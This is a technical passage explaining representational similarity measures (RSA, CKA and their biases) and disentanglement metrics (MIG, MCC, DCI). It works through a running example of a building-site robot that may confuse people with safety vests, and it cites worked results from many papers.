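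The measures also give low scores to a faithful code that is curved. Suppose a model stores a person's direction from the robot, which can be any angle, as a point on a circle, with one latent for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. The code is exact, but a linear probe for the angle has an R² of only 0.61, and a linear fit on the angle explains just 30% of the variance of the two latents. Linear probes can also fail when a model represents more concepts than it has latent dimensions, even if each concept has its own direction. A poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing, and a good one doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Engineers who only need a correct readout can fit the two-argument arctangent to the circular code, freeze it, and use it at the new site.

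## Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment

A linear probe has trouble reading a person's direction from a circular code, but the larger the angle between two directions, the further apart their points lie on the circle. A measure that compares frames in pairs can detect this relationship without fitting a readout. The best-known measures of this kind are representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). They provide evidence about whether a representation is organised around a concept, and researchers also use them to compare networks with each other and with brains.

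### Comparing frames in pairs

RSA comes from neuroscience, where a brain recording and a model have no units in common that one could match up. For the robot, it would take four steps:

1. Run a set of frames through the model and store the representation of each.
2. Compute a dissimilarity for every pair of frames, such as the squared distance between their latent vectors, or one minus the correlation between them. The results form a square matrix with zeros on the diagonal.
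3. Build a second matrix for the same frames from a reference. With concept labels, an entry is 0 if two frames have the same label and 1 if they do not. The entries can also come from people who rate how different the frames are, or from the latents of another system.
4. Correlate the entries above the diagonal in one matrix with those in the other, using either the values themselves or only their ranks.

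If the reference is the angle between two directions, the circular code gets a perfect rank correlation.

Latent B, which responds to vests, does well on this test at the training site. Two frames differ in B if only one shows a vest, and they differ in label if only one shows a person. The two matrices differ on a pair only when exactly one of its frames is an exception, meaning it shows a person without a vest or a vest without a person. This happens in 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.9% of pairs, so the correlation is 0.92. At the new site, half of all frames are exceptions, so the matrices differ on half of the pairs and the correlation is 0.

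### From Gram matrices to CKA

CKA uses dot products instead of distances. Let X be a table with one row per frame and one column per latent, after subtracting each column's average. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. An entry is large and positive if both frames deviate from the average in the same direction. A second table Y, which may be a single column of labels or another network's latents, gives L = YYᵀ in the same way. Linear CKA treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

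CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA lies between 0 and 1. With one latent x and one concept y, the numerator is (Σ xᵢyᵢ)² and the denominator is Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ², so it is the squared correlation. Latent B has a correlation of 0.96 with "person" in training, so its CKA there is 0.96² ≈ 0.92. At the new site, its CKA is 0.

Rotating or reflecting the representation leaves CKA unchanged. If Q is the rotation or reflection matrix, the new Gram matrix is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all latents by the same number s multiplies K by s², which cancels in the fraction, and centring removes any constant offset. RSA with squared distances has the same invariances, but if RSA uses correlations between latent vectors, a rotation can change the result, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural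 Networks*.

Stretching one latent more than the others changes CKA, as its inventors intended. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that no statistic that ignores every invertible linear transformation can meaningfully measure similarity when a representation has more dimensions than data points. With so many dimensions, a linear transformation can turn almost any arrangement of the data points into almost any other.

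These invariances are useful for comparing two networks, but they allow a high score even when a readout frozen at the training site fails. Suppose that at another site latent A were 0 when a person is ahead and 1 otherwise. RSA and CKA against "person" would both be 1 there, but the frozen readout would be wrong in every frame.

### Scores for a person and a vest

The table gives the scores against "person" for several sets of latents. Because each variable here splits the frames evenly, RSA with squared distances and CKA give the same numbers.

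| Latents in the representation | Training site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| A and B, with B multiplied by 3 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| A and B, with A multiplied by 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Every set except B alone contains a latent that reads "person" perfectly at both sites. The scores still range from 0.11 to 1, because CKA compares the whole arrangement of frames with the labels and does not pick out the latent that matches. A single concept makes the dependence explicit:

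CKA = (share of the representation's variance that the concept explains) × √(effective number of dimensions)

For a concept coded as a single variable, linear CKA is the concept's reverse predictivity (the fraction of the representation's variance it explains) times the square root of the representation's effective number of dimensions. This number, also called the participation ratio, is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals d if the variance is spread evenly over d directions, and 1 if all of it lies in one. Both factors depend on variance, so if "person" explains 1% of the variance of a representation with 25 effective dimensions, CKA is 0.05, even if a probe on that representation never makes a mistake.

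### Easy features take more of the variance

How much of the variance in a model's representations a concept explains depends on more than how useful the concept is to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on vectors of 32 binary inputs to report two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, the networks got both right on every held-out example, so both features mattered equally to the output.

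The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the examples formed two clusters determined by the easy feature alone. Its share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, mostly while the network was learning the hard feature. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap came from the many ways a hard feature can be computed. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of it. They found similar biases in language and image models, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed them.

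A vest is plausibly easier for the robot to detect than a person, because a vest appears as a patch of fluorescent pixels, while people vary in shape and posture. A model could learn to detect both perfectly and still arrange its frames mainly by whether they contain a vest. Its similarity to the "person" labels would then fall at the new site, as in the row where B is multiplied by 3, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the model could no longer detect people.

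### An average over every possible concept

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give CKA a meaning in terms of readouts. Take any target z, which assigns one number to each frame. Fit the best linear readout of z from each of two representations, with a penalty on large weights, and multiply the two outputs frame by frame. The sum measures how far the readouts agree, and up to a constant it equals

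agreement on z = zᵀ K L z

If z is random, with uncorrelated values of equal variance, the average agreement is proportional to Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. Dividing this by the geometric mean of each representation's average agreement with itself gives linear CKA. CKA therefore gives some information about what can be decoded from the representations, which answers the objection that geometry is unrelated to function. But it averages over all possible labellings of the frames, and almost none of these match a concept that people have a word for.

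Because CKA is an average, it can be high even when the one concept that matters is missing. For example, one robot might have latent A and a tripled latent B, while a second has the same tripled B but a coin flip in place of A. At the new site, the CKA between them is 81/82, or about 0.99, but their agreement on "person" is exactly 0 because the second robot's latents contain no information about people. Engineers who care about one concept can compute the agreement on it directly. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all targets, which show how far agreement on a single target can be from the average.

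The same framework covers canonical correlation analysis, which first rescales a representation so that all its directions have equal variance. A and B together then score 0.71 against "person" at both sites, regardless of B's scale. But the score depends on the number of latents, and adding 98 that are unrelated to people would lower it to 0.1.

### High scores from optimised noise

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested how high a similarity score can go without task-relevant information. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. During the optimisation, they checked whether a linear classifier could decode the task from the adjusted noise as well as from the recordings.

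In one of the five datasets, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. Even when CKA was close to its maximum, the optimised noise carried less information than the recordings about which of the two the monkey was attending to. The threshold for a good score also varied by measure and dataset. On another dataset, the score at which the noise held 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, a score above 0.5 was enough on that dataset, but the moving-dot dataset required more than 0.8.

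Cloos and colleagues explain the weakness of CKA by calculating what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component, the k-th:

CKA ≈ (Σλᵢ² − λₖ²) / Σλᵢ²

CKA squares the variances, so small components have little effect on it. In the example of the two robots, the variances are 9 and 1, and losing the component that represents people lowers CKA by about 0.01. The corresponding angular Procrustes score is 0.71, because that measure is more sensitive to small components. On the dot-watching data, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. Similarly, in the theory of Harvey and colleagues, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that readouts agree on average, but the reverse need not hold.

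### Too many latents and too few frames

CKA can also be high by accident. Every frame is similar to itself, so both Gram matrices have large positive entries on the diagonal, and these entries agree whatever the representations contain. With many frames, the other entries outweigh them. With few frames and many latents, the diagonal dominates. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for two unrelated random representations with P₁ and P₂ latents and N frames, which simplifies to

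CKA ≈ √( P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) · P₂/(P₂ + N + 1) )

For 100 frames and 10,000 latents on each side, the formula gives a score of 0.99. In their test, the researchers compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had 10 to 250,000 features. By the formula, the score should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of features grows, even though the matrices are unrelated.

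An unbiased estimator of the sum in the numerator corrects this by removing the contribution of the diagonal. The resulting debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and stayed at zero for random matrices of any size. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the brain activity of people who had looked at the same pictures. Standard CKA was high, but it hardly changed when they shuffled the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong picture, and with magnetic recordings it did not change at all. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for real brain scans, but showed no similarity for the real magnetic recordings. Anyone who reports a similarity score can run the same shuffling test, since shuffling takes one line of code.

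### Low scores for unchanged behaviour

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* describes the opposite failure. In it, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove what happens to CKA between a representation and a copy in which some of the points have moved together in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the points that stay‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) · √(effective number of dimensions)

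where ρ is the share of points that stay, at most half. In the robot's case, suppose that all frames with a person move along a direction that the person classifier ignores. The classifier makes exactly the same decisions as before, with the same margins. But if "person" explained 1% of the variance over 25 effective dimensions, CKA between the old and new representation tends to 0.05.

A single outlier has an even larger effect. With 10,000 frames and ten effective dimensions, CKA tends to 0.0003 as one frame that started at a typical distance from the average moves farther and farther away. Such points occur in real networks. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the high similarity between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant data points.

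Unrelated activity also lowers CKA and RSA scores. A set containing a copy of latent A and 9,999 unrelated latents of equal variance has a CKA of 0.01 with latent A alone. This was a problem for Qian and Pehlevan (2025) in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, because they wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to an existing network. A network can bring both scores close to 0 by keeping the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the others with irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network's activity predicts the old one's. Adding irrelevant activity can't reduce that measure.

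A symmetry in the input can have the same effect without any extra activity. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds to half of the circle, most strongly at its preferred direction, and the preferred directions are a quarter turn apart. The whole set can be rotated by any offset φ. A linear readout with suitable weights recovers the direction exactly for every φ, but the dot product of the responses to two directions at right angles is sin φ · cos φ, which varies between 0 and 0.5. The similarity between "ahead" and "left" might therefore be 0 in one robot and 0.5 in another, even though the direction can be recovered equally well from both. The offsets are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, which a rule about people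 ahead does not. A readout fitted to one offset and then frozen would also give wrong directions for another.

### How freely similarity and function can vary

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how large this freedom is in a two-layer linear network with hidden layer h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ keeps the output the same for every input but changes the dot product of two hidden vectors from hᵀh′ to hᵀQᵀQh′. The researchers describe all solutions that reach the lowest possible training error and prove that, without further constraints, these solutions allow almost any similarity matrix. To illustrate this, they arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant.

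The similarity matrix is unique among solutions with the smallest weights, and among those with the smallest hidden activity and output weights. Small random changes to the weights harm these solutions less than others, so a need to withstand such changes could explain why networks often end up with similar geometries. Good performance on new data and resistance to input noise do not make the matrix unique. Braun and colleagues conclude that RSA reliably reflects similar function only when a constraint makes the matrix unique.

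Their proofs cover linear networks, but they also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image. In another simulation, a linear decoder fitted to a network's hidden layer soon failed as the weights drifted among equivalent solutions, although the network's output did not change. A software update could therefore break the readout that a robot's safety rule depends on, even if the robot's behaviour stays the same.

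One response is to leave geometry out of the definition. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls two representations similar if neither holds information about the input that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Under this definition, a representation with latents A and B is equivalent to one with latents A and 3B, because rescaling a latent loses no information. The definition still covers the whole representation, so it does not isolate the concept of people either.

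### When a hard task forces agreement

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that networks have much less freedom in practice. They start from the idea that harder tasks have fewer different solutions. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's latents into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match up to a change of scale. They prove that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment of every unit whose nonlinearity the task uses. They also prove that if two minimal networks, meaning networks with no redundant units, match at the final layer, then they match at the earlier layers too, apart from rare exceptions.

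These theorems don't make raw RSA and CKA scores reliable, because a network can contain several copies of the same unit. Nine copies of latent B change CKA exactly as much as multiplying B by three. Yamins and Nayebi therefore split the similarity matrix into a core, which the task determines, and a remainder due to duplicated or rescaled units. The remainder can dominate the raw comparison, but several methods can remove it, and the same kind of theorem then applies to the core as to the units. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two representations have a nearly perfect linear CKA, one fits the other well after rotation and scaling.

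This is compatible with the proofs for linear networks, where the similarity matrix also becomes unique once a constraint removes the extra freedom. The two positions differ over how close real networks come to being minimal, which Yamins and Nayebi leave as a question for future work. They also have to assume that learning does not steer networks towards the rare exceptions.

Even if the assumptions hold, the theorems concern two solutions to the same task. If detecting vests is enough to do well at the training site, two minimal networks may both represent vests rather than people. Their similarity is evidence that they represent people only if confusing vests with people lowers performance on the training task.

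### Human judgments as the reference

Human judges can supply the second matrix directly, for example by rating how similar two frames are or by picking the odd one out of three. This requires no definition of the concept in advance, but a judgment of overall similarity mixes many concepts. Suppose the judges' ratings behave like a representation with latents 2A and B, so that a difference in people adds twice as much distance as a difference in vests. Compared with these ratings, latent A scores 1.00 at the training site and 0.97 at the new one, while latent B scores 0.95 and 0.24. On training frames, the ratings hardly distinguish a latent for people from one for vests, although the judges weight people more heavily.

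Engineers can ask a narrower question, such as how differently the robot should treat two frames, or choose frames that differ only in whether a person is present. Both bring the judgments closer to ordinary labels for "person ahead", but also bring in the disagreements about riders and half-hidden people. Engineers can't expect a model to match the judges better than the judges match each other. The NeuroAI Turing Test, which Yamins and Nayebi cite as a goal for models of the brain, allows for this by accepting differences as large as those between individuals.

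Closer agreement with brains may have general benefits. Murphy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained networks to have a high CKA with activity in a visual area of macaques' brains. The resulting networks behaved more like people and were harder to fool with deliberately misleading images. This is some reason to expect more robust representations overall, but a network can improve in this way without acquiring a reliable latent for any particular concept.

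### Which measure, and on which data

A similarity score depends on the images used to compute it. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets and checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. These relative similarities were most consistent among models trained on images without labels, and less consistent among image classifiers and among models trained on images with captions. Similarity between representations correlated with similarity in task performance on datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of natural object, but hardly at all on specialised images.

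The choice of measure matters as much. In their *ReSi* benchmark, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on 14 network architectures and seven datasets. No measure was consistently best. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The best measure for vision models was Jaccard similarity, which is rarely used and counts how many of an example's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations.

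One of the six tests closely resembles the problem of the vest. The researchers added artificial shortcuts to the training data that always, sometimes or never gave away the correct label, and trained five models at each level. They then compared the models' representations on test data with random shortcuts. A good measure should give higher similarity to pairs of models from the same level than to pairs from different levels. A measure scores 1 on the test if it separates the two kinds of pairs perfectly.

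| Measure | Graph network | Language model | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Each column covers only one model and one dataset, so the results may not carry over to other cases. At least for the image classifier, similarity measures can distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't. The robot's engineers could use this if they had frames in which vests and people vary independently, and some models they knew to rely on vests or on people. But with such frames, they could also test the readout directly.

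Models that rely on different cues can look alike when they are compared on frames where people and vests appear together. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) cite this as a known flaw of similarity measures in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They study a different comparison, called stitching, in which a small trained connection feeds the output of one network's first layers into another network's last layers. Ordinary stitching can also fail to distinguish networks that rely on different cues, so they generate artificial inputs that the first network represents almost exactly like real ones, and train the connection on these. If the first network responds only to vests, such an input can keep the vest and lose the person. A second network that responds to people will treat the artificial input differently from the original, and the stitched network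 will no longer imitate the second network well. In their experiments with image classifiers, this method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed.

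## Disentanglement scores

RSA and CKA compare whole arrangements of frames, so they do not show which latent matches a concept. Disentanglement scores test whether a representation has one latent for each factor. A factor is a concept whose true value researchers know for every example, usually because a simulator generated the data. In a disentangled representation of a building site, one latent might respond only to people, another only to vests and a third only to the time of day, so a safety rule about people could refer to the first latent alone.

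Models rarely store factors exactly as people write them. A model may change their order, flip a sign or measure distance on a curved scale. Every score therefore treats some changes as harmless, but which changes depends on the score. Two codes for the robot help compare the scores ("code" is a common word for a representation in this field). The perfect code is (A, B), with one latent for people and one for vests. The mixed code, (2A + B, A + 2B), holds the same information but combines both factors in each latent.

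### Finding the factor that stayed fixed

Two early scores are named after β-VAE and FactorVAE, which are both variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few latents and reconstructs the image from them, and these two also push the latents towards statistical independence. Both scores need a simulator that can hold one factor fixed while varying the others at random.

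To compute the β-VAE score, researchers choose one factor and generate many pairs of images, with both images in a pair sharing the same value of that factor. They take the absolute difference between the latents in each pair and average it over the pairs. If a latent encodes only the fixed factor, its average difference is zero. A linear classifier then predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) found that a model can score 100% even if it fails to encode one of the factors. Their model encoded the horizontal position, vertical position and size of simple shapes but ignored their orientation. The classifier could still identify orientation as the fixed factor, because only then did all three latents have nonzero average differences.

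The FactorVAE score, a replacement for an earlier metric, is computed by first dividing each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, then finding the latent that varies least in each batch of images that share a fixed factor. Each latent is assigned by majority vote to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment gives the correct factor. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, notes that the score can be rescaled to account for the accuracy of random guessing.

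The mixed code gets a perfect FactorVAE score. With "person" fixed and vests varying independently, 2A + B keeps 20% of its usual variance and A + 2B keeps 80%, so the metric always selects the first latent. With "vest" fixed, it always selects the second. A code can therefore mix factors and still score perfectly, as long as a different factor dominates each latent.

Because the simulator varies vests independently of people, these scores describe the new site better than the training site. If the engineers had to build batches from recorded training frames, the correlation would return. In a batch of 64 frames that all show a person, there is a 27% chance that they all show a vest too, and then neither A nor B varies.

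### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no classifier. The mutual information I(z; c) is the number of bits by which knowing the latent z reduces uncertainty about the factor c, and the entropy H(c) is the total uncertainty about c. The mutual information gap, or MIG, compares the two latents that are most informative about a factor:

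MIG for c = ( I(best latent; c) − I(second-best latent; c) ) / H(c)

The overall score is the average over all factors. Chen and colleagues subtract the second most informative latent's score from the highest to penalize two kinds of code. If a code mixes factors, several latents are informative about each one, so the gap between the top two is small. The gap is also small if a second latent duplicates the information in the first. Researchers usually sort continuous latent values into bins before counting. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 10,000 examples and 20 bins per latent.

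At the training site, latent A provides the full bit of information about "person", and latent B provides 0.86 bits through the correlation with vests. The perfect code therefore has a MIG of 0.14 for both "person" and "vest". At the new site, the MIG is 1, although the latents have not changed.

The mixed code has a MIG of 0 at both sites because its first and second latents each determine both factors. The first latent, for example, takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations of person and vest. In training, a code with perfectly separate latents has a MIG only 0.14 higher, even though the mixed code does not separate the factors.

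To study how correlated factors affect training, Chen and colleagues used synthetic faces that differed only in two viewing angles and drew some combinations of angles up to four times as often as others. Training produced disentangled models less often when the sampling was uneven. The imbalance is larger in the vest example, where the common combinations are 49 times as frequent as the rare ones. A lower MIG on such data can mean that the model is worse, but it can also mean that the factors share information, so that even a perfect code would score below 1.

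MIG can also be too high, because it measures whether each factor is concentrated in one latent, even if several factors share that latent. *FAVAE* (2019) describes models that gathered all the factors in one latent and scored well. If the robot had only the latent 2A + B and a second latent that never changed, its MIG would be 1 for both factors at both sites, because the second latent would carry no information to subtract.

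### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers who work on identifiability study when a model is guaranteed to recover the true factors, apart from harmless changes. They usually measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 conference and journal papers in this area published between 2020 and 2025. MCC appeared in 25 of them, R² in nine, and DCI, a family of scores based on probes, in two. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces MCC to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses it to check whether each latent matches one factor.

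MCC takes three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every latent and every factor, and drop the minus signs.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of latents and factors with the highest total correlation.
3. Average the correlations of the chosen pairs.

The pairing matters because a model may store the right factors in a different order. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) explains, two independent latents in swapped positions would score 0 without the pairing. With ordinary correlation, a latent must be a straight-line function of its factor to score 1. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) instead uses rank correlation, which gives a score of 1 to any curve that always rises or always falls.

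*ICE-BeeM* also uses MCC without labels to compare models trained from different random starting points. A high score means that training reliably finds the same latents, but those latents may not match the human concept.

Joshi and colleagues derive how mixing and correlation interact. Suppose a latent equals one factor plus ε times another of equal variance, and the correlation between the two factors is ρ. The correlation between the latent and its main factor is

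r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

In the mixed code, ε is ½. At the training site, where ρ is 0.96, r is 0.996 for both latents, so MCC is also 0.996. At the new site, where ρ is 0, MCC is 0.89. The mixing is equally strong at both sites, but it barely lowers MCC at the training site because adding some "vest" to "person" changes little when the two almost always coincide.

MCC can be high even when a code has a worse fault than mixing. A code made of two copies of latent B contains information about people only through vests. At the training site, one copy is matched with "vest" at a correlation of 1 and the other with "person" at 0.96, so MCC is 0.98. At the new site, MCC falls to 0.50.

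### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

DCI is a set of three scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018) compute from probes in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They train one probe per factor and record how much each latent contributes to its predictions. For the probes, they use either a lasso or a random forest. The lasso is a linear model that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and a latent's importance is the size of its weight after all variables are scaled to the same variance. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a latent's importance is the share of splits that use it.

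Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of latent i for factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. With K factors and L latents, the scores for a single latent and a single factor are

disentanglement of latent i: Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

completeness of factor j: Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

The sums are negative entropies. Dᵢ is 1 if a latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Cⱼ is 1 if the probe for a factor uses only one latent and 0 if it uses all latents equally. The third score, informativeness, measures how well the probes predict the factors. Eastwood and Williams report it as an error, while later work subtracts the error from 1 so that higher is better. DCI completeness is largely unrelated to concept completeness, which measures how well a whole set of concepts reproduces a model's predictions.

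Here is an invented importance matrix for three latents and two factors:

| | Person | Vest | Share of all importance | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Latent 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cⱼ | 0.70 | 0.37 | | |

Latent 2 has a total importance of 0.6, one sixth of it for "person" and five sixths for "vest". The entropy of that split is 0.65 bits, so its disentanglement is 0.35. The overall disentanglement weights each latent by its share of all importance, so unused latents do not count. It is 0.45 · 1 + 0.30 · 0.35 + 0.25 · 1 ≈ 0.80. "Vest" has low completeness because two latents are equally important for it. Overall completeness is the unweighted average over the factors, which is 0.54.

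For the robot's mixed code, the exact linear formula for "person" is two thirds of the first latent minus one third of the second. The importances of the two latents are therefore 2/3 and 1/3 for "person" and 1/3 and 2/3 for "vest", so disentanglement and completeness are both 0.08. These values are the same at both sites because the exact formula doesn't depend on how often people wear vests.

This stability disappears with a little noise. Suppose again that A is wrong in a random 5% of frames, and that we fit a linear probe to the code (A, B). At the training site, the probe for "person" gives B 72% of the importance, and disentanglement is 0.16. At the new site, a newly fitted probe gives B zero importance, and disentanglement is 1.

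Disentanglement scores also depend heavily on the choice of probe. Eastwood and Williams trained several models on computer-generated images of a teapot with five factors, two for the viewing angle and three for colour. The disentanglement of an ordinary variational autoencoder was 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with random forests. For β-VAE it was 0.66 and 0.90, so which of the two models scored higher depended on the probe. The viewing angle around the teapot runs in a full circle, like the direction of a person from the robot, and every model spread it over several latents. Eastwood and Williams expected this, since one latent on an ordinary number line can't represent a circle without a break.

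They also note that disentanglement and completeness lose their meaning when the data depend on the factors only through a linear combination and the factors' distribution looks the same in every direction. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the true factors from a rotated version of them, so any alignment between latents and factors is accidental, and only informativeness remains valid.

### How hard the information is to use

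Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added a score for explicitness, which measures how complex a probe must be to read the factors. They train a series of increasingly flexible probes and plot the loss, meaning the average prediction error, against the probe's capacity. From this curve they compute

E = 1 − (area between the curve and its lowest loss) / ( ½ · range of capacities · (baseline loss − best possible loss) )

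E is 1 if the simplest probe reaches the lowest loss, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value as the probe's capacity grows. A representation of pure noise also has an E of 1, because no probe does better than the simplest one. Explicitness therefore means little without informativeness. The extended framework also includes size, the number of factors divided by the number of latents.

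A representation can have perfect explicitness and no disentanglement. When the researchers multiplied the true factors by a matrix that spread each one evenly over all latents, informativeness and explicitness were both 1 in theory, while disentanglement and completeness were both 0. The measured disentanglement was 0.13 on MPI3D, a set of about a million real photographs of a robot arm with seven labelled factors. Explicitness, which measures ease of use, also depends on the type of probe. For this mixture it was 1.0 with neural-network probes, the simplest of which were linear, but 0.72 with random forests, which fit sums of many inputs poorly.

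In the same experiments, raw MPI3D images scored higher on disentanglement than β-VAE with random forests (0.84 against 0.39) but lower with neural-network probes (0.22 against 0.46). A likely reason is that a decision tree can pick out single pixels that happen to matter for only one factor. A camera image does not have separate latents for the shape of an object and the angle of the arm, so a high disentanglement score from a random forest needs to be compared with the score for raw pixels.

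Eastwood and colleagues then asked which score predicts how useful a representation is for other tasks. Across 30 representations and 14 artificial tasks, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with linear probe performance, while disentanglement and completeness correlated with it much more weakly. The tasks were simple functions of the same seven factors, with no distribution shift.

### What each score forgives

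The table lists changes to the true factors that still allow a perfect score, assuming noise-free latents and enough data.

| Score | Harmless changes |
|---|---|
| MCC with ordinary correlation | New order, flipped signs, new scale, added constants |
| MCC with rank correlation | The same, and any steadily rising or falling curve applied to one latent |
| MIG | New order, and any one-to-one change to the values of one latent, apart from the effects of binning |
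| DCI disentanglement and completeness, flexible probe | New order, and any smooth invertible change to one latent |
| Informativeness, linear probe | Any invertible linear mixture |
| Informativeness, fully flexible probe | Any invertible change |

*DCI-ES* proves several of these links for codes with as many latents as factors. If disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness all equal 1, the simplest probe is linear, and all variables have the same variance, then the latents match the factors up to order and sign. If only explicitness is below 1, each latent may be a nonlinear function of a single factor. If only informativeness and explicitness equal 1, the latents are a linear mixture of the factors.

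If retraining reversed the sign of latent A, every score in the table would stay the same, because each is computed with a matching or probe fitted to the new data. As with RSA and CKA, a high score therefore does not guarantee that a frozen readout will still work after retraining.

For the two codes without noise, the scores are:

| Score | Perfect code, training site | Perfect code, new site | Mixed code, training site | Mixed code, new site |
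|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 1 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| DCI disentanglement, linear probe | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| DCI informativeness, linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In training, MIG is misleadingly low for the perfect code, and MCC is misleadingly high for the mixed one. The mixed code can still support a safety rule. Its first latent is above 1.5 exactly when a person is ahead, at both sites, so a fixed threshold of 1.5 never fails. With a threshold of 0.5, the readout is right in 99% of training frames but only 75% of frames at the new site. The robot's safety therefore depends on the threshold, which doesn't affect any of the scores.

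### Four properties that no metric has together

Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics themselves. They constructed codes from known factors by formula, without training any network, so a wrong score could only be the metric's fault. Most of their experiments used 1,000 samples and five factors. They asked for four properties: the score should not depend on correlations between the factors, it should fall when the code loses independent information but not when it drops a redundant factor, it should not change when a code has more latents than it needs, and it should be close to 0 for noise. Their verdicts were:

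| Metric | Ignores correlation | Detects lost information | Ignores extra latents | Near 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

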